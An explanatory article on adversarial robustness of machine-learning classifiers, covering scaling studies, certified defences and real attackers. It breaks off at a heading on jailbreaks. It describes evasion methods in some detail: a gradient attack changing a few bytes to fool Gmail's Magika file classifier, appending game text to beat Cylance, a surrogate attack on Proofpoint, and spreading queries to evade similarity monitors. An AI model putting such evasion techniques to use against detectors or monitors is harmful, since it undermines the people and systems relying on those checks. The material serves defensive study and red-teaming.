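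Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from data. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now add millions of synthetic ones made by diffusion models, a type of image generator. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect on one vision transformer by varying the mixture and testing with 40 steps of PGD. Training on 90 per cent synthetic images, rather than the original images alone, raised robust accuracy from 56.85 to 73.77 per cent and accuracy on unaltered images from 77.16 to 94.40 per cent. Synthetic images alone did almost as well as the best mixture. Vision transformers need a lot of data, so other designs may gain less.

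Wu and colleagues also varied the network's size and the length of training. The original network had a robust accuracy of 71.31 per cent. A larger network reached 72.17 per cent, and training the original one three times as long gave 72.52 per cent. Training the larger network five times as long gave 74.97 per cent.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict such gains. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the loss:

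$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, while *E* is the loss that remains however large they get. Better synthetic images lower *B* and *E*. According to the fit, the previous record holder had too many parameters for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network less than a third the size of the record holder on more images, with the same total computation. The smaller network was about one percentage point more robust. A larger run set a new record of 73.71 per cent.

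| CIFAR-10 model | Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% (20 steps of PGD) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% (AutoAttack) |
| Leaderboard's most robust model | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% (AutoAttack) |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% (AutoAttack) |

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that network size and training data have to grow together. With the standard 1.28 million training images, their medium-sized network had a robust accuracy of 54.7 per cent under PGD, and a larger one that took over three times as much computation to train reached only 54.9 per cent. The larger network reached 68.2 per cent when they added more than a billion captioned images from the web and trained for much longer. They reduced the computation by training first on shrunken images with attacks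 of only one or two steps, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. In a test on a small network, using a one-step attack in the first stage gave the same final robustness as using a three-step one, so a weak attack can be enough for most of the training if a stronger one follows. Their best model took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best, and they estimated that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

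Adversarial training seems to take proportionally less compute for larger language classifiers. In a case study on spam, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* found that larger models needed a smaller fraction of their original training compute to reach the robustness target.

### A ceiling near 90 per cent

Because of the constant *E* in their formula, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 per cent, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their record model took a little over 10²¹ operations. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, and better training methods would change it, but it suggests that more computation alone won't solve the problem.

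The researchers examined the 2,629 adversarial images that their best network got wrong, to see where the limit might come from. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label them. By the team's criterion, 727 no longer recognisably showed the labelled class. In some, the object had become too indistinct to identify. In 39 per cent of the 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46 per cent, very close to the predicted ceiling.

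The study used only three labellers, all from the research team, and the agreement between the two figures could be partly luck. The altered images are stronger evidence. A change of 8 levels in every pixel is faint in a large photograph, but CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and to fool a robust network the attack has to alter features that people also use. When the attack has turned a horse into a convincing deer, "horse" is no longer clearly the right answer. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent, so most of its errors are still real.

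### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*VanillaBench* compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. In pairs with exactly the same design, the robust model was on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet (at the L-infinity budgets above). The most robust leaderboard models trail the best ordinary models of any design by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. The ordinary models' scores come from published papers and model collections, so training methods differ as well. Some robust models also had additional training data, which would make the true loss of accuracy larger than the comparison suggests.

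Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in one simple setting no classifier can avoid a trade-off. The label *y* is +1 or −1, equally often. The first feature is a strong clue that is sometimes wrong, and the other *d* features are very weak clues:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

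Let *p* be 0.95, *d* be 10,000 and *η* be 0.03. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95 per cent of the time. One that uses the sign of the weak features' average is right 99.87 per cent of the time, because the average is centred on +0.03 or −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that centre from +0.03 to −0.03, which cuts the second classifier's accuracy to 0.13 per cent. The first classifier keeps its accuracy, because the first feature's values are two units apart and a shift of 0.06 is too small to turn one into the other.

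A cleverer combination of the features cannot escape the problem. After the attack, 95 per cent of positive examples have a positive first feature and weak features that look exactly like those of a negative example. Among unaltered negative examples, 5 per cent have the same appearance. The classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so whatever it gets right in one it gets wrong in the other. Each percentage point of ordinary error can therefore buy at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, if *δ* is the ordinary error rate,

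$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate in this setting can have a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that these are not proper adversarial examples. Once the attacker has shifted the weak features, the opposite label is more likely under the distribution, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct. Whether this objection matters depends on what decides the correct label. If the first feature stands for something people see, such as the shape of a dog, and the others for patterns too faint to notice, people would keep the old label, and the example is a fair model of the problem with photographs.

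The proof does not show that photographs are distributed this way. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that in standard image collections, images from different classes are more than twice the usual attack budget, ε, apart. A classifier could store every correctly labelled image and give each input the label of the nearest one. An attacker who moves one of these images by at most ε leaves it within ε of the original and more than ε from every image of another class, so the label cannot change. This classifier is both accurate and robust on these images, and the paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". It acknowledges that an unlimited supply of images might include a few closer pairs from different classes.

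However, a learner doesn't start with every image stored. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs tasks in which a robust classifier exists but is very hard to learn. Each input is a row of numbers. The sign of the last number gives the label unless an attacker flips it. The other numbers are each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of them. An ordinary learner quickly learns to use the last number. A robust one has to learn the arbitrary rule, and knowing the labels of some combinations doesn't help it predict the others. With 30 such numbers there are over a billion combinations, so a learner with a million examples has seen fewer than one in a thousand and can only guess the labels of the rest.

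Experiments with more data fit the idea that robustness depends partly on having enough examples. As Wang and colleagues went from their smallest network and data set to their largest, accuracy rose from 73.0 to 83.3 per cent on unaltered images and from 52.5 to 68.2 per cent under attack. With a fixed amount of data and computation, making a network more robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, lets the designer control this trade-off by adding a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and attacked images. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight of this penalty from 2 to 6, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.21 to 93.07 per cent. Robust accuracy stayed close to 71 per cent and was highest at a weight of 3, so a heavier penalty can reduce accuracy on unaltered images without improving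 robustness.

### Changes the model was not trained on

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes used in training. Mądry and colleagues' digit-recognition network held up well against changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in its training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that.

A model can lose more accuracy when the distance measure changes than when the budget does. Wang and colleagues trained their best ImageNet model only against L-infinity changes of 4/255, where it keeps 71.0 per cent accuracy. It keeps 70.4 per cent against L2 changes of up to 2, but only 46.7 per cent against L1 changes of up to 75. L1 is the sum of all the changes, so a budget of 75 lets an attacker move 75 of the image's 150,528 colour values from one end of the scale to the other. Training on faint changes to every pixel includes few examples of large changes to a few pixels. The 46.7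 per cent is still about 13 points higher than the best earlier figure for a model trained in the same way, so scale helps here too. Scionis and colleagues point out that the available benchmarks do not cover robustness to sparse changes, so a model can lead a leaderboard without being tested against them.

MultiRobustBench, a 2023 comparison of defended models, also included attacks that distort an image's shape or change its colours. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that accuracy under the worst of MultiRobustBench's attacks was lower than random guessing. A designer can train on several kinds of change at once, but each one adds computation, and an attacker may still use one the designer left out.

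### Exact verification

As Jung and Szyller note, a single counterexample would refute a certificate, which is a stricter claim than a reported robust accuracy. The accuracy figure already allows for failures, so one more adversarial example hardly affects it.

The most direct way to get a certificate is to check every case. In most image networks, a unit is on when its weighted sum is positive, and off, outputting zero, when the sum is negative. If every unit stays on or stays off throughout the allowed region, the network is linear there, and a simple calculation finds the attacker's best change. Each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Ten such units give 1,024 cases, 30 give about a billion, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

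Verification programs avoid most of this work by ruling out whole groups of cases at once, but they can still be very slow in the worst case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all of them. Exact verification is practical for small networks and for larger ones trained to have few undecided units, but not for the largest image classifiers.

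### Interval bounds

A faster method gives up exactness. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it, and passes the intervals from layer to layer. Take a network with two inputs and two units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad \text{score}=h_1-h_2$$

The network outputs "yes" if the score is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.1), the units output 1.1 and 0.7, so the score is 0.4 and the network outputs "yes". Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.05. The value of *h*₁ is smallest when *x*₁ is smallest and *x*₂ is largest, which gives 2 × 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.95. The value of *h*₂ is largest when both inputs are largest, which gives 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.80. The score therefore cannot fall below 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, which proves that no allowed change alters the network's output.

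| | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| *x*₂ | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.2 |
| *h*₁ | 0.95 to 1.25 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| *h*₂ | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Score, by interval bounds | 0.15 to 0.65 | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| True lowest score | 0.25 | 0.1 |

At a budget of 0.1 the proof fails because the interval for the score includes negative numbers, but the answer is still safe. Both units stay on throughout the region, so the score is exactly *x*₁ − 2*x*₂, which never drops below 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The interval is too wide because the method combines the lowest *h*₁, which needs *x*₁ to be 0.5, with the highest *h*₂, which needs *x*₁ to be 0.7, and no single input can have both values.

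This imprecision builds up from layer to layer in a deep network, and the final intervals for a normally trained network are usually too wide to prove anything. Designers therefore train the network on the bounds, by minimising the worst loss that the intervals allow. The network then learns weights that keep its intervals narrow, but this restricts what it can represent and lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. A related method, CROWN-IBP, adds linear bounds, which partly track how two units depend on the same input.

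Designers can also limit how sensitive each layer is. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* uses 1-Lipschitz networks, in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A change of L2 size *r* to the image then moves the list of output scores by at most *r*, and the gap between any two scores by at most √2 × *r*. If the top class leads by 1, no change smaller than 1/√2, or about 0.71, can alter the answer. This certificate takes almost no extra computation, but the limit on sensitivity again makes it harder to fit the training data.

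### Randomised smoothing

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a tight guarantee for a method that treats the network as a black box, which allows it to work for networks of any size or design. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the image, asks the network for a label, and repeats this many times. The final answer is the label that gets the most votes. If *f* is the network and the noise has a standard deviation of *σ* in each pixel value, the smoothed classifier is

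$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\text{noise})=c\big),\qquad \text{noise}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

A small change to the image hardly alters the collection of noisy images that the network votes on, so it can't alter the vote by much. If the top class has a probability of at least *p*, above one half, then no change with an L2 size below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a Gaussian distribution lies. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

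The formula comes from considering the least robust network that could have produced those votes. If 90 per cent of the noisy images were labelled "dog", that network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance *r* towards the boundary lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − *r*/0.5), where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The probability is still 0.75 at a distance of 0.3 and falls to one half at 0.64. For any other network with the same votes, the probability at each distance is at least as high.

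Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident only that *p* is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. The certificate therefore has a small, known chance of being wrong. Certifying one image can take 100,000 runs of the network, and even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius at that confidence level is only about 1.9. Adding more noise can widen the radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

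### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and with a certificate covering a stated distance. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent at an L2 distance of 0.5. In 2022 Carlini and others raised this to 71 per cent by removing the noise with a diffusion model before passing the image to a classifier, using pretrained models without retraining either. On CIFAR-10, Bohang Zhang and colleagues reported about 40 per cent in the same year for the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, using a specially designed network. Later work may have improved on these figures.

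The 71 per cent is similar to the best score for adversarial training on ImageNet, but it applies to a much smaller set of changes. An L2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly over 150,528 values, changes each by about a third of one brightness level, whereas the L-infinity budget allows a change of four levels in every value at once. Covering that whole budget would take an L2 radius of about 6.1, more than three times the largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify with noise of 0.5.

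On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 40 per cent and accuracy under attack is 75 per cent for the same budget. These figures come from different networks, and designers had to restrict the certified one to make its proofs work, so the 35-point gap does not measure errors that attacks have missed. The gap can be small for easier tasks. It was less than one percentage point for the certified digit classifier that Croce and Hein tested with AutoAttack.

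A certificate covers only changes within its stated threat model. Even a harmless-looking sideways shift of one pixel can fall outside it. Along a sharp black-and-white edge 100 pixels tall, the shift changes 100 pixels from one extreme to the other, which in a greyscale image is an L2 distance of 10, more than 15 times the radius of 0.64 in the example above. Rotations, new lighting and stickers can also fall far outside the guarantee. Poisoning isn't covered either, because the proof applies to the network as already trained.

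A certificate establishes only that a model's answer stays the same, not that it is right. A model's wrong answer can be certified too, and an attacker who is free to choose the image can look for one that the model gets wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues' altered photographs point to a further problem at large budgets. If a change within the budget can turn a horse into something that people would call a deer, a certificate for the original photograph guarantees that the model will still classify the altered one as a horse.

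## Do the threat models describe real attackers?

Most of the image defences described so far assume an attacker who starts from somebody else's photograph and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers work under that restriction. They found none, although more than fifty recent papers on defences had assumed it.

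### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to send.

| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | Walking past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
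| Anything that carries a certain message or function | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers can see the difference but don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. Spammers who send advertisements as images have even more freedom, because they draw the whole image from scratch to get past the filter, so there is no original to compare it with. Some attackers would benefit from a subtle change, because it might go unnoticed for longer. But if no invisible change worked, they could still make a visible one or start from a different image.

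Researchers often justified small perturbation budgets with the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind knocks signs over too, so designers have to build cars that can cope with a missing sign. A fallen sign attracts attention, while a few stickers might stay up for weeks, but to go unreported the stickers only have to look harmless, not be invisible.

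An attacker may not need to alter the input. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker sends ordinary inputs and waits for a mistake. Defences that reduce accuracy on such inputs make this attack easier. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs from 4.8 to 12.7 per cent, so an attacker who picked photographs at random would need about 8 attempts on average instead of 21.

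Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the digit classifier from the same work, which nobody had broken within its budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, and left the digits easy to read. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. An even simpler attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the model and typically found an error within six queries.

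### What a small budget can measure

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, had helped to make small perturbation budgets popular. He and his colleagues had intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to score. If a change is small enough, the correct label stays the same, so a program can count a model's errors without anyone looking at the altered images. With larger changes, a person has to judge whether each image still matches its original label.

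Researchers had hoped that a solution to the toy problem would also work against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that this had not happened, because the best defences trained directly against the chosen distance measure and did not seem to resist much else. Later results were a little better. For example, Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet model only on L-infinity changes, and it also had some resistance to L1 changes. Training against changes within a small budget can therefore help against some unknown attacks, but not reliably.

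A small budget can also serve as a minimum test. An attacker who is allowed to make any change that preserves an image's content is also allowed to make changes that nobody notices, so a model that fails against small changes is not secure against that attacker. Passing the test proves much less, as the digit classifier showed. The argument also assumes that the attacker can find the small changes. Someone with a photo editor and no copy of the model could draw a line across an image, but would probably never find the right faint pattern.

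Goodfellow's co-authors held that a defence should count as less secure if it makes more ordinary errors. He disagreed, arguing that security depends on how easily attackers can find errors, whether the errors are repeatable and whether they transfer between models. For example, the signed gradient step leads to just one of all the possible images, yet it fools most undefended models. He thought designers should weigh ordinary errors against errors caused by attacks by estimating how often attacks will occur.

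Figures from Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, show how this works. They trained the same network for CIFAR-10 in two ways. With ordinary training, it was 93.07 per cent accurate on unaltered images and 2.25 per cent accurate under projected gradient descent (PGD). With adversarial training, the figures were 82.60 and 51.59 per cent. If a share *q* of all inputs comes from attackers using PGD, the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall when

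$$q>\frac{93.07-82.60}{(93.07-82.60)+(51.59-2.25)}\approx 0.175$$

Adversarial training is therefore worthwhile only if more than 17.5 per cent of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, the threshold drops to about 2 per cent. The right choice depends on how often real attackers use such methods and how much damage they do when they succeed.

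### How phishers evade a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. It held more than 1,600 reports at the time, but a search for "evasion" returned only two and a search for "adversarial machine learning" only six.

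They then studied a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, for instance to recognise company logos, and refers uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it referred 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most targeted websites. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

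The tricks on the 100 pages were simple. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On 16 pages they had left the name out. On one page they had written "Passwrd" for "password", much as spammers had misspelled "viagra" twenty years earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues thought the phishers were unlikely to have used gradients for any of this, but acknowledged that they could only be certain by asking them.

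The study covered only pages that left the detector uncertain. If a phisher had used gradients to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, the analysts would never have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and often work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients.

In a 2021 evasion contest, contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors, which returned the probability that each submitted page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

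| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two experts, who made their last submission on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not described |
| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

Researchers often measure the efficiency of a black-box attack by the number of queries, and the winners used the fewest. But they needed detailed knowledge of web pages and far more time than the person who came third. The times are not strictly comparable, because the winners waited to see how the other teams did.

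Apruzzese and colleagues also examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89 per cent considered only deep learning and 63 per cent used images. Only 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where attackers are already active. One in five papers tested a real system, and 27 per cent did not mention costs. The researchers stressed that they were criticising the overall selection, and that each paper could be sound on its own.

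Network intrusion detection shows a similar gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a detector. Outsiders usually cannot query these detectors, and they cannot freely change one feature of the traffic, because many features depend on one another.

### How much access do outsiders have?

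In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what someone outside the company could see or change. Only 4.1 per cent described a system open to white-box evasion, where an outsider can both inspect the model and send it inputs. The share rose to 34.6 per cent when the researchers also counted systems where an outsider can send inputs but can't inspect the model.

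They also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Number of queries | Systems that allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

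Grosse and colleagues concluded that research concentrates on a range of query limits that is rare in practice, since companies mostly allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. This somewhat overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow outsiders more, so it is possible on about 24 per cent of the systems.

Research on poisoning also often assumed a strong attacker. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, but 71.6 per cent of the practitioners said outsiders had no access to their training data. Some attackers could get around this by planting data on public websites that companies use as sources of training data.

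The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and 70 of the participants left some questions unanswered. The survey also counted every system equally, whether or not anyone would want to attack it. It may understate the risk from surrogates, because 48.1 per cent of participants said they adapted models from third parties, and an attacker can use the original model as a surrogate if it is public.

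Some published attacks assume access that the supposed attacker is unlikely to have. Eykholt and colleagues examined a 2023 attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse with full knowledge of the model. In one version, the attacker also knows roughly 30 per cent of the week's access requests, or nearly 25,000. Eykholt and colleagues estimated that a doctor seeing 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of only 140. Someone on the hospital's technical staff might know enough, but could probably bypass the software.

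### Field cases and what they required

Reported cases differ widely in how much the attacker had to know. The table separates crimes from demonstrations by researchers.

| Case | What it took | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Spam sent as images | Images drawn to get past the filter | Spammers |
| Face checks for US unemployment benefits, 2020 | Masks, deepfakes, or pictures of other people | Fraudsters |
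| Face checks in China's tax system, 2018 | Sharp photographs, a deepfake app and a modified phone | Fraudsters |
| Road signs with stickers | Full knowledge of a sign classifier, and a printer | Researchers |
| A speed-limit sign with tape, 2020 | Tape, and a car to test it on | Researchers |
| Cylance's malware detector, 2019 | A copy of the product, and time to take it apart | Researchers |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Scores that the filter revealed, and a surrogate model | Researchers |

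None of the criminals needed to know how the model worked. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. US prosecutors say a man in New Jersey later used wigs and fake driving licences to get past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The pair who defrauded China's tax system used a phone that sent deepfake video to the checking software instead of the camera's picture.

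The sticker attack did need gradients, which its designers used to calculate a pattern of black and white stickers that would fool a sign classifier from various distances and angles. In the much cruder tape attack, researchers at the security company McAfee used a short strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the camera system in two 2016 Tesla models read it as 85. Anyone with a roll of tape could copy this attack, which makes it more worrying for carmakers than the stickers, although it worked on an older camera system.

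Researchers at the company Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered a machine-learning malware detector sold by Cylance and found that it strongly favoured files resembling a particular video game. When they appended text from the game to malicious programs, the detector accepted most of them. This was a "good word attack" of the kind Lowd and Meek had described for spam in 2005. The researchers needed a copy of the product but did not need gradients.

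Proofpoint's email filter added its scores to the headers of the emails it checked. Researchers sent it a large number of emails, trained a surrogate model on the scores, and used the surrogate to design messages that got through. Hiding the scores would have made the attack harder without any change to the filter's own model.

### When gradients are the easier route

The malware checks on Gmail attachments are a partial exception to the rule that attackers have easier options than gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked these checks with Google's permission. Running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow, so Gmail used a small neural network called Magika to identify each file's type and choose a suitable scanner. Google had published Magika's code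 and weights, and Gmail ran the same version, so anyone could have made a white-box attack.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file: the first 512, the last 512 and 512 from the middle. The attack uses gradients to find the bytes that matter most, tries new values for them and keeps the change that gives the lowest loss, where lower is better for the attacker. It alters only bytes that the format ignores, such as those in comments, so the file still works. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90 per cent of cases across seven common file types.

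Nasr and colleagues then successfully sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. They had picked a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect. They also had to remove the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail otherwise sent the file to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification. The recipient's computer would then have to recognise the file type from its contents, as Ubuntu did. Even with these conditions, the attack could save a criminal a lot of work, because steering a file away from a specialised scanner with a standard attack and a few bytes is much easier than hiding what the malware does from that scanner.

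The study also gives a reason to count changed bytes even when the changes don't need to be invisible. Nobody inspects the bytes of an attachment, so a criminal could change 1,000 as easily as 13. But the count measures how fragile the model is and lets researchers compare defences. When the researchers retrained Magika from a different random starting point and kept the new weights secret, attacks that changed 10 bytes and were computed on one surrogate model succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent when the attacker had the weights. Attackers could make up much of the difference by training several surrogates.

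The researchers therefore developed a stronger defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail. Even an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to beat it 20 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues wanted only to make the attack difficult enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the system, and did not claim to have solved the problem of adversarial examples.

### From the model to the whole system

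Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's defences against spam. The first detects automated activity, the second checks whether an account obtained its permissions legitimately, and the third detects unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content itself, using the kind of image classifier that researchers usually attack. A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually can't tell which one blocked a post. A black-box attack that sends thousands of similar images would probably fail at the first layer.

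Eykholt and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on their CIFAR-10 networks. Their detectors raised an alarm if an image was too similar to one of the last 50 queries. Without monitoring, PGD and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, eventually found an adversarial example in all 100 trials. On the adversarially trained network, one of the detectors caught PGD in 93 trials and Square Attack in 87 before the attack succeeded.

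The PGD result has little practical value, because an attacker who can compute the model's gradients already has a copy of the model and can run the attack on their own computer. The Square Attack result is more relevant, although attackers could spread their queries over many accounts or send enough unrelated images between attempts to push the earlier queries out of the detector's memory. Both methods take extra time or money.

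Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include such costs. A designer would estimate how likely an attack is from what the attacker would gain and spend, multiply that likelihood by the damage, and compare the result with the price of a defence. If an attack would cause $100,000 of damage and is likely to happen once in five years, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, so a defence that costs $50,000 a year is not worth buying. These estimates can quickly become outdated. In 2022 a gradient attack needed an expert, but by 2025 an AI agent could attempt one on a published defence for a few dollars.

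Two public catalogues help designers consider threats to more than the model itself. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems such as classifiers, they consider control over training data, labels, inputs, model parameters and source code, and the ability to send queries. Each class of attack has a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. NIST introduced the codes partly so that companies could build products for checking compliance. The taxonomy does not cover conventional attacks on the surrounding computers, which are listed in other catalogues.

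ATLAS, a catalogue run by the US non-profit organisation MITRE, covers attacks from reconnaissance to final damage. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. It also introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique, so designers can separate documented threats from possible ones. The lowest grade, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in research, and the highest means that attackers have used it in a real incident.

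Recent additions reflect a change in what people attack. MITRE (2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 new case studies, with wider coverage of language models and of agents that act with little supervision. These numbers do not measure how common attacks are, because the case studies include demonstrations by researchers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) matched 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 47 AI vendors, but that count does not measure how common attacks are either, because the database also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

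In some recent incidents, attackers used AI as a tool rather than attacking it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional attacks. Such cases show that attackers are adopting AI, but they are not evidence that anyone is using gradients to attack deployed classifiers.

Red teams must decide which parts of a system to attack first. When MITRE investigated the open-source agent OpenClaw in February 2026, its researchers mapped the steps of possible attacks and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one can stop several attacks. Microsoft's AI red team described its approach in January 2025, after testing more than 100 generative AI products. The team first considers what a system can do and what harm could follow, then chooses a method of attack. One of its lessons was that attackers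 can break an AI system without computing gradients. In a product that processed video, for example, the weak point was an outdated piece of ordinary software.

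## How far does the approach carry over to language models and agents?

A language model writes text, and an agent built on one can also use tools, for example to send email or edit files. Security researchers judge both by what a capable attacker could make them do, as they did with spam filters. But the methods developed for image classifiers assumed a fixed list of classes and a limit on how much the attacker could change a picture, while most attacks on language models involve no fixed list of outputs and no comparable limit on changes to the input.

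### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

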